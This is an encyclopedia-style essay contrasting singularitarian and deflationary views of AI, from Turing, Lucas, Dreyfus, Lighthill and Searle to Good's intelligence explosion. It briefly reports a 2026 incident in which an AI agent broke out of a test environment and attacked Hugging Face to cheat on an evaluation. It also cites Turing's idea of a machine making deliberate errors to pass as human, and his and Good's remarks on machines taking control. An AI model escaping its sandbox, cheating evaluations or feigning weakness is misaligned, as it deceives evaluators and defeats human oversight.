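# Singularitarian and deflationary positions on the significance of artificial intelligence

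## What the two camps disagree about

People have disagreed since the 1950s about how much artificial intelligence (AI) matters, with singularitarians at one end and deflationary writers at the other. Singularitarians expect AI to begin building better AI, so that machines pull further and further ahead of human beings, and they think people should act now to shape or prevent this. Deflationary writers think AI matters much less than singularitarians do. Writers between the two think AI already changes what people do and how they see themselves, whether or not it thinks and whether or not it ever pulls far ahead of human beings.

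"Deflationary" covers two opinions that have little in common. Some deflationary writers argue that real AI is impossible because machines cannot think, however good the engineering. Others accept that AI exists and works, but call it an ordinary or overrated technology. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Müller (2020) summarized a few decades of debate in slogans, using "AI is impossible" for the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's position in 1972 and "AI is just automation" for the mathematician James Lighthill's in 1973. Müller's slogans for the singularitarian camp, "AI will solve all problems" and "AI may kill us all", both assume that the technology will develop very fast, though they sound like opposites.

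### The terms

An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, so that capability rises faster and faster. The statistician I. J. Good named it in 1965. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing some or all of the work of building its successors, and it need not lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" both when humans still do almost all of the work and when AI does all of it, and he includes loops whose gains "quickly fizzle out". *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a technical roadmap, also separates the two ideas, because AI systems may get better at improving AI for a few generations without sustained acceleration.

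Some writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up a definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the subject, under which self-improvement is recursive only if it increases the system's capacity to improve. A chess program that gets better at chess by playing itself would not qualify, because it gets no better at making chess programs.

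People use "singularity" in several senses. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, an agent running on two of OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted Altman's idea of a gradual change, in which each new ability soon becomes routine, with the unmistakable break expected by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the word. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished a loose sense, meaning ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, from a very strict sense, meaning a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers himself uses the word for the kind of intelligence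 explosion Good described, whether or not it reaches infinity. Altman's remark is easiest to defend in the loose sense, which makes it a fairly weak claim.

The *singularity hypothesis* is the more definite claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than humans. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) describes it as the claim that such systems will become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". Someone could reject the hypothesis and still expect AI to overtake people slowly, or by a modest margin.

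*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Researchers disagree about how to test for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this with the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people, producing a score from 0% to 100%. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so a machine that matched it would not be general either. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but it weakens the singularitarian case less, because an intelligence explosion needs a machine that is very good at AI research, and such a machine might be poor at many other things.

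People also confuse AGI with "strong AI", the philosopher John Searle's name for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. Müller distinguishes the two, but in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, the philosopher Floridi (2022) lists them as two names for "true AI". In Müller's usage, a machine could reach AGI by performance alone, without settling whether it understands. Much confusion comes from reading a denial of strong AI as a forecast about what machines will be able to do.

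A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Chalmers defines it as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, requires it to be more capable than large organisations of people. An AI that outperforms a research institute might still fall short of Chalmers's standard.

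The deflationary side calls AI a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy, as electricity did, usually over decades. The comparison with electricity treats AI as important, but it is deflationary because it implies slow change. Genewein and colleagues allow that even AGI may turn out to be what the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a "normal technology", in which case its effects would be no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and slow enough for societies to adapt.

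### Three shapes of growth

Whether progress explodes depends on the shape of its growth curve. Under *exponential* growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Genewein and colleagues give a current example. Each year, hardware gets about 1.5 times better for the money, investment in it grows by a factor of about 2.5, and more efficient algorithms triple what a given machine can do. Genewein and colleagues round the product of these factors, about 11, down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years.

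Under *hyperbolic* growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity rises. Chalmers quotes an illustration that Yudkowsky published in 1996. In it, computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and computers take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years of work in one. The following doublings take six months, three months, and so on, and the infinite series adds up to four years.

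*S-shaped* growth starts almost exactly like exponential growth and then flattens towards a ceiling. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1. The exponential one doubles every year, the hyperbolic one follows Yudkowsky's series, and the S-shaped one has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7.5 |
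| 3.5 | 11.3 | 8 | 10.3 |
| 3.75 | 13.5 | 16 | 12.0 |
| 3.9 | 14.9 | 40 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 16 | no finite value | 13.9 |
| 7 | 128 | – | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | – | 91 |

The hyperbolic quantity is the smallest of the three for three and a half years, and the exponential and S-shaped quantities are hard to tell apart for about as long. A few years of data on AI progress may therefore fit all three shapes reasonably well.

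The first two both follow the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is capability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability feeds back into further progress. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, with a vertical asymptote at a finite date (the column above has r = 2 and k = 1/4). Ord gets the S-shape by subtracting kA²/K from the exponential's growth rate, kA. This term is negligible at first and halts growth when A reaches the ceiling K.

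Writers on the subject do not always distinguish exponential growth from faster-than-exponential growth. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines an explosion as AI developing better AI, each time faster than the last, "resulting in exponential growth". But if each round brought the same proportional gain in less time than the one before, the growth rate would rise, and growth would be faster than exponential.

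The two camps disagree about how high the ceiling on AI capability is and how soon progress will slow on the way there. Critics often point out that real curves flatten. Floridi borrows a joke from *The Economist*, which noted that the average American turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30, and projected that turkeys would outgrow the planet within 6,000 years. The joke applies to anyone who extends a trend forever, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes capability will really go to infinity. A hyperbola can describe part of the growth well and fail near the top. If the top is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, people living through that growth would have little reason to call it a plateau.

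The tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues calculate is in computing resources, not ability. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much compute as the last, this exponential growth adds only one step a year.

### Why it matters that every computer is a Turing machine

Some deflationary arguments are based on what a computer is, not on growth. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each rule specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, given its current internal state and the symbol under the head. Two rules are enough to print 010101 without end: in state 1, write 0, move right and go to state 2; in state 2, write 1, move right and return to state 1. Longer lists of rules can add numbers, play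 chess or run a chatbot.

Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which says that if a problem is computable, some Turing machine can compute it. *Turing Machines*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why the limits of Turing machines also apply to real computers. Turing gave his machine unlimited tape and time, so a real computer can do no more than a Turing machine can. He proved that no Turing machine can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, so no real computer can either. Floridi notes that quantum computers face the same limits.

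Proven limits therefore apply to all future computers, but what follows from them is less clear. In Floridi's reconstruction, the people he calls AItheists argue that true AI cannot exist because AI is just computers, computers are just Turing machines, Turing machines only manipulate symbols, and symbol-manipulators cannot think. The last step is the philosophical claim, and Turing's mathematics does not prove it. Knowing that a machine is a Turing machine also reveals little about its skill, since a mainframe from 1970 and the newest AI data centre fall under the same theorem but differ enormously in what they can do.

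### Four questions

Arguments about the significance of AI tend to run four questions together:

- Can a machine think or understand?
- Will AI improve itself at an accelerating pace?
- How large will the effects of AI be, and how soon will they come?
- What has AI already changed in how people act and see themselves?

The two camps disagree about several questions, and an answer to one does not settle another without some further premise. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, which extends an essay of March 2015, Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths, University of London, combines answers that most readers would not expect to find together. He was replying to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had told an interviewer that AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate and supersede humans. Bishop thinks Hawking was wrong about the mechanism.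 He argues that computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight, so they will never replicate all human faculties, and a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the same AI alone. Yet he agrees with Hawking that machines may threaten human existence.

He sees the threat as "Artificial Stupidity". An autonomous weapon may be unable to tell a soldier from a frightened mother running after her children, and several such systems reacting to one another could escalate a border incident before anybody stepped in. His mildest example is the most convincing. In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon, each responding to the other, pushed the price of an out-of-print book about flies to $23,698,655.93. His military example, the armed robots that South Korea had placed along its border with the North, fits less well, because human operators controlled them from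 a command centre. Still, the position is coherent, because a catastrophe of this kind requires speed, weapons and bad judgement, and a machine can have all three without having a mind.

Chalmers thinks machines can have minds, but his argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on it. In that argument he measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, and he observes that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent". Anyone who argues that there will be no explosion because machines do not understand must therefore also claim that this lack of understanding will cause failures in performance.

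Bishop says that broad aspects of human mentality will always be beyond the reach of computers. Unlike claims about consciousness, this one can be tested, and later results count against the part about mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list mathematical results that AI systems have since produced, including a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. Bishop could reply that the system proved the theorem without any insight. But if machines can get such results without insight, their lack of it is no reason to expect them to stall at AI research.

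The size of AI's effects is also a separate matter from acceleration. Genewein and colleagues work out what would happen if the computing cost of a fixed AI task kept falling fourfold a year, with no gain in what the best systems can do. A job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten, which would be a very large change without an explosion. The reverse could also happen, with capability racing ahead in laboratories while hospitals, courts and factories adopted it at their own pace. Economists call the spread of a technology into actual use *diffusion*.

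The question of what AI has already changed concerns the past and present, so forecasts cannot settle it. Floridi thinks today's machines are no cleverer than a toaster, but that they have unsettled people's idea of themselves without needing to think. People saw skill at chess as a sign of intelligence and their purchases as free choices, but a phone can now beat a chess master and software can predict what people buy.

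These questions are easy to confuse, as one reply to Altman's remark shows. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) gives two reasons for thinking he is wrong. The first is that a language model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it, and making a better one takes a new training run that humans start. The second is that human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, so there is no single scale on which a machine could overtake people. The first reason is about self-improvement, but it applies only to a system that rewrites itself while running. Good's loop needs one AI to help build the next, and Riemer and Peter grant that models already generate training data and write code for the systems around them. The second reason is about the nature of intelligence. Neither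 it nor their remark that AI is reshaping a great deal of work shows whether AI research is about to speed up.

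## Arguments that machines cannot think, 1950 to 1994

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as "too meaningless to deserve discussion". If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd. He proposed replacing the question with a game. Most later arguments against thinking machines are either that there is something a machine could never do in the game or that doing well in it does not show any thought.

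### The imitation game

In the first version of Turing's game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A computer then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, Turing replaces the woman with a man. People now usually call the game the Turing test and describe it as telling a computer from a person.

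Typing hides the players' looks and voices, and the questions can cover almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the player declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem, and takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764, answering 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing does not mention the error, but he later explains that a machine playing well would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

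Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose the imitation game for that reason, so losing does little to prove that a machine cannot think. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play well.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. No program managed this by 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California, San Diego, ran the three-player game with five-minute conversations. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, and interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. The prediction therefore came true about 25 years late. Turing also expected that by 2000 people could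 speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", which has still not happened.

### Turing's nine objections

Turing answered nine objections to the idea that machines can think. Some are predictions that a machine will do a task worse than a person, which anyone can check by giving a machine the task. Others are claims that a machine lacks a soul or feelings however well it performs, so no test result could count against them.

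| Objection | Turing's reply | Does it predict worse performance? |
|---|---|---|
| Only an immortal soul can think | God could give a soul to an elephant, or to a machine | No |
| Thinking machines would be too dreadful | People who feel this need consolation more than refutation | No |
| Mathematical logic sets limits to every machine | Nobody has shown that people are free of such limits | Yes |
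| A machine feels nothing | By that standard nobody can know that other people think | No |
| A machine will never be kind, learn, make mistakes or enjoy strawberries | People generalise from the machines they have seen, which are crude and built for narrow purposes | Mostly |
| A machine originates nothing (Lady Lovelace) | Machines often surprise their makers, and they can learn | Yes |
| Nerves vary continuously and computers work in steps | A computer can imitate a continuous machine closely enough for the game | Yes |
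| No rulebook covers everything people do | People may obey laws of nature without following a rulebook | Yes, in later versions |
| People have telepathy | Put the players in a telepathy-proof room | Yes |

Turing took telepathy seriously, and wrote that the statistical evidence for it was overwhelming. Few scientists would agree now.

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered that she could judge only from the evidence she had. The Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including any that did originate things. He added that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out what his own instructions implied. He thought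 philosophers and mathematicians tend to forget that a person can know a fact without knowing all its consequences. He expected critics to reply that the surprise came from a creative act of his own, not the machine's, and he thought this reply led back to the argument about feelings.

Turing's better reply to Lovelace's objection comes at the end of the paper. He estimated that programming an adult mind by hand would take about sixty people fifty years, if none of their work was wasted. He suggested instead writing a simple program like a child's mind and educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. The teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it, so it makes little sense to insist that the machine does only what somebody knew how to order. Modern AI developers are in much the same position, since they design the training but cannot fully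 explain what it produces. Lovelace's objection has failed as a prediction about performance, because AI systems have proved theorems whose proofs nobody knew.

In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing answered that, on this view, one could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine, and that another person thinks only by being that person. He expected most critics to accept the imitation game rather than this conclusion. He imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends its choice of "a summer's day" over "a winter's day" in its sonnet, and doubted that Jefferson would call such a performance an easy contrivance.

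This reply is weaker than it looks, because a person can doubt that a computer has feelings without doubting that other people do. The belief that other people have feelings can rest on their having the same kind of body and brain as well as similar behaviour, and a computer shares only the behaviour.

### Gödel's theorem

The mathematical objection became the most elaborate of the nine. A formal system is a set of starting assumptions with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any consistent system that can handle simple arithmetic, a statement G that amounts to "this system has no proof of G". If the system could prove G, it would have proved something false, so it cannot prove G. G is therefore true, and the system is incomplete because it cannot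 prove this truth.

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, built an argument against thinking machines on this theorem:

1. A machine has a definite number of rules and starting assumptions, so anyone with enough time and paper could write out its operations as proofs in a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, its system has a Gödel statement, which the machine cannot produce as true.
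3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the statement is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the person's mind is not that machine.
5. The same steps work against any other machine that anyone proposes, so the mind is not a machine at all.

Adding a machine's Gödel statement to its assumptions does not help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel statement that it cannot prove. A rule for adding such statements forever does not help either, because a machine with that rule is still a definite machine and has its own Gödel statement.

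Lucas could have based his argument on Turing's 1936 proof that no Turing machine can solve certain problems. Looking back in Lucas (2003), *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, he granted that this proof was easier and applied more directly to machines, but he thought Gödel's theorem gave him something more.

Turing had anticipated Lucas's argument in 1950. He wrote that people also give wrong answers, and that a person who catches out one machine has not triumphed over all machines at once. Lucas replied that anyone who says the mind is a machine must say which machine it is, and that he then needs to find only one flaw in that machine. This is a fair answer to Turing's point about triumphing over all machines, but it does not address his simpler remark that nobody had proved the human intellect free of similar limits.

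The trouble is in the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent. A strong enough system can prove that conditional statement too, so a person can outdo the machine only by knowing that the machine is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If the person's mind is itself the machine, the person would have to establish their own consistency, which such a machine could not do.

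The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be machines, but inconsistent ones. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so there is no truth that an inconsistent machine cannot prove. Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes, which people withdraw when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He later argued that people must assume their own consistency to think. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that people could be obliged to assume this and still be wrong. Lucas himself mentions as a precedent that the simplest theory of sets, which he describes as deeply embedded in common sense, turned out to contain a contradiction.

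The philosopher Paul Benacerraf attacked a different part of the third step in 1967. To write a machine's Gödel statement, someone has to understand the machine's rules in detail. If the human mind runs on rules, they may be far too complicated for anyone to understand, and then nobody could write their Gödel statement. Benacerraf thought the argument shows at most that either no formal system captures human arithmetical ability, or one does and people cannot comprehend its specification. Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him find the statement. That might work, but needing such help seems to weaken the case that a single mind is superior to a machine.

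C. H. Whiteley's reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), called his argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley's counterexample is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, though everyone else can see that it is true. Nobody concludes that their minds are of a different kind from his.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's Gödel argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He drew much larger conclusions from it, including that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics. Critics dispute both the Gödel argument and the step from it to physics, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even if the mind were not a machine in Lucas's sense, that alone would not show that quantum physics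 was the reason.

Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem predicts only an extremely narrow limit on what machines can do. He allowed that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and his argument requires each machine to fail only on a statement constructed for it. Recent mathematical results by AI therefore don't refute Lucas, though they do refute the view that Gödel's theorem shows machines lack the insight needed for hard mathematics. The theorem is also hard to apply to chatbots, because it concerns consistent formal systems and chatbots often contradict themselves.

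Lucas also conceded most of what singularitarians want to claim, though admirers of his argument tend to leave this out. He thought a sufficiently complex machine might "begin to have a mind of its own". He would then stop calling it a machine and say that people had found a second way of bringing minds into the world.

### Dreyfus on context and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a brother who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND hired Dreyfus through this connection to assess the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), begins with predictions that Simon made in 1957. Simon had said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value.

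Dreyfus compared these claims with the record. Admirers had praised a geometry program for discovering a new proof about isosceles triangles, but he traced the proof to Pappus, in about 300 AD. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. The American government had spent some 16 million dollars on machine translation and had learned mainly that the problem was hard. Everywhere he saw quick success on easy cases followed by a stall, and he compared researchers who counted this as progress to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon.

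Dreyfus argued that a human chess player takes in the whole board at the edge of awareness, and that this makes one area look interesting. He called this "zeroing in", and distinguished it from "counting out", the step-by-step checking that was all programs could do. A player in one of Simon's transcripts begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then works through possible moves. Newell and Simon themselves thought a human player considers fewer than a hundred positions before moving, far too few to find the undefended piece by checking everything.

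The difficulty is worse outside games. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past races, but the decisive fact might be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody can list all such facts in advance. A program could never finish examining them all, but if it ignored them it would sometimes miss one that mattered. Language presents a similar problem, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings depend on their own context. A program that needed the exact meaning of the surrounding words before it could settle the meaning of any word would go in a circle. People avoid this by leaving meanings vague until they need to be more precise.

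Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems, but could make only limited progress on complex ones such as chess. He called everyday activity that depends on context, including using ordinary language, solving riddles and recognizing distorted patterns, "totally intractable". He thought progress on such activity would need "computers of an entirely different sort", and the only prototype he knew of was the brain.

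The 1965 paper criticises one assumption at length, that human thought is built from simple associations. In his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus attributed four to AI researchers:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works with something like on–off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind applies formal rules to bits of information.
- The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can express everything people know.
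- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, which symbols can represent one by one.

According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Dreyfus thought AI could succeed only if at least one of the four assumptions he attributed to its researchers was true. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he also argued that intelligence depends heavily on the body. People know how to use a hammer or cross a crowded room through bodily skill, without consulting a description of the hammer or the room, and their needs and purposes make some things around them stand out as relevant. A computer has no body or needs, so Dreyfus thought it would have to get all this from explicit facts, and that there would never be enough of them.

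AI researchers were furious. Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" about the accusations against Simon. In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game of chess to an MIT program.

Dreyfus was right at first about the pace of progress. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, did not lose a match to a computer until 1997, thirty years after Simon's date. The winner, IBM's Deep Blue, relied heavily on counting out, examining up to 200 million positions a second. Twenty years later DeepMind's AlphaZero, also running on digital hardware, learned chess by playing against itself and used a neural network to pick out the moves worth examining, which is fairly close to zeroing in.

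Nearly all of Dreyfus's case is about what digital computers can do, so the evidence of the last few years counts heavily against it. In 2026 digital computers translate, converse, solve riddles and recognise distorted images, all of which he classed as intractable. Neural networks run on ordinary digital computers, which he said lack tolerance of ambiguity "by definition", so a defender cannot easily call these networks the different sort of computer he asked for.

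Dreyfus's diagnosis of AI's difficulties has held up better than his prediction about its limits. Nobody succeeded by writing down everything a person knows about a subject such as racehorses. The systems that work learned what is relevant from enormous numbers of examples, and nobody has a list of the rules behind it. His claim that intelligence requires a body may still hold for physical skills, but it does not hold for conversation or programming, which language models do without one.

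### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI to help it decide on grants. His survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, took two months and opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also contains replies by other scientists. Lighthill approved in principle of advanced automation and of computer models of the nervous system, but he saw little value in the work meant to connect them. He called this work "Building Robots", and it included most research on general intelligence. Müller's slogan for Lighthill's position, "AI is just automation", leaves out his support for brain research.

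Lighthill, a mathematician, singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, the "combinatorial explosion". The number of ways to combine the items in a body of knowledge grows explosively as items are added. In chess, for example, if each player has 30 possible moves at every turn, looking two moves ahead means examining 900 positions, four ahead 810,000, and ten ahead about 590 trillion. A computer a thousand times faster could search only about two moves further.

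Lighthill found that programs could escape the combinatorial explosion only when programmers gave them a great deal of human knowledge about one particular problem. The best chess programs judged positions with a formula that people had worked out from experience, and they still played only at the level of a good English county club. He credited the people with the intelligence and the machine with only speed and reliability. The most admired program of the day let Terry Winograd of MIT converse with a computer about blocks on a table. Even for this tiny world it needed a large computer and ran slowly, and Lighthill feared that the explosion would hinder anything much bigger.

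John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote that "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed". In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he pointed out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic, in the usual sense, is a device for reducing it. He also thought Lighthill had overlooked the field's main purpose, which was to study how problem-solving works, whether in a person, an animal or a machine. Yet McCarthy conceded that some colleagues had been too optimistic about general methods. He also lost a £250 bet that computer chess would improve greatly by 1978.

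The *Lighthill Report* led the British academic establishment to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade, according to the overview published with it.

Lighthill's argument is about what machines could do before 2000. Scientists had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by then, and he was right to doubt it. He was also right that general systems able to learn from a large body of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century. He was wrong to think that reading handwriting was "completely out of reach", because banks had machines reading handwritten cheques in the 1990s.

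The arithmetic of the combinatorial explosion still holds, but it applies to searching through all the combinations. Learning later made it possible to avoid most of that search, though Lighthill noted that nobody at the time considered learning programs applicable to chess. His report is good evidence about AI in 1973 but not about AI in 2026.

### Searle's Chinese room

By 1980 Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had a program that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burned, it could infer that he had not eaten it. Supporters of strong AI held that such a program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that no program, including this one, could understand anything merely by running.

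He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, a language of which he knows nothing. Rules in English tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he returns answers. He becomes so good at this that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, and he still does not understand a word. The argument is short:

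1. A program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. A person could follow any such rules, and give perfect answers in Chinese, without understanding Chinese.
3. A computer that runs the program has nothing more to understand with than the person has.
4. Therefore running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle thought it was obvious that a machine could think, since human beings are machines of a sort, but he denied that the right program would be enough. He argued that the brain produces understanding through its physical and chemical powers, and that an artificial device would need powers equal to those. Whether some other material could have them was, in his view, a question for experiment.

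According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. But this assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing in him does. Defenders of the reply say that memorising the rules creates a second system in the same head, and that the man may know no more about what it understands than about what his neurons are doing. Searle accused them of begging the question by insisting that the system must understand, but they can fairly make the same charge against his insistence that it does not.

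The size of the rulebook also affects how convincing Searle's story seems. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces. A person doing one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word or part of a word. This doesn't change Searle's logic, but it gives some reason to distrust anyone's intuition about what would be going on in the room.

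The *robot reply* puts the computer in a body with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle thought this conceded that handling symbols was not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He gave a similar answer to people who proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. A man could run the simulation by opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

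Other critics asked, as Turing had asked Jefferson, how anyone knows that other people understand Chinese except by their behaviour. Searle replied briefly that he was asking what people have when they understand something, and that how others find out is a separate problem. He was right about this, so success in the imitation game does not refute him.

Searle assumed that the machine performs perfectly, so nothing a language model has done by December 2026 could count against his argument. For the same reason, the argument gives no reason to expect AI to stall. If the man in the Chinese room were given a rulebook for AI research, he could use it to design a better rulebook without understanding a word of it.

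## The singularity as a forecast and a movement, 1965 to 2007

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, whether or not it understands anything. Turing, who had broken codes with Good during the war, had a similar idea by 1951. He expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and to take control at some stage, in a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012). Good described a specific mechanism for this, first in 1959 and then in the 1965 version that people still quote.

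### Good's argument

The argument takes up only a few sentences of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its steps are:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
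4. Those machines could design better ones again, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step is fairly safe. If people build the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, it can probably improve on their work. The fourth step depends on assumptions that Good did not state.

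He assumed that designing machines is an intellectual activity like any other, which a clever enough machine could do by thinking. But AI researchers often can't tell whether a design works until they build and train it, and a cleverer designer would still have to wait for the result.

He also assumed that each round of design would keep bringing substantial gains. Suppose the first machine improves on human work by 10%, the next adds 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The rounds could continue forever without the total improvement reaching 22%. Good (1962) had acknowledged that progress might run out, writing that it was hard to see where the "saturation point" would be, and that much depended on whether people could program a computer in ordinary typed language. He thought they could do so if and only if nearly perfect machine translation was possible. Language models now do both jobs well,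 so that obstacle has largely gone, though there may be others.

Finally, he assumed that intelligence is the only scarce input. Even a brilliant chip design needs a factory to make the chips and electricity to run them. If research needs these too, ten times as much intelligence might bring much less than ten times as much progress. These objections don't refute Good, because self-improvement could still go a long way before it hit a limit, but they do count against his word "unquestionably". Chalmers later rebuilt the argument and stated more of its premises explicitly.

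People often leave out Good's condition about docility when they quote him. The collection of his quotations at organism.earth, for example, ends the sentence at "need ever make". The condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, and people could trust that explanation only if the machine was already cooperative.

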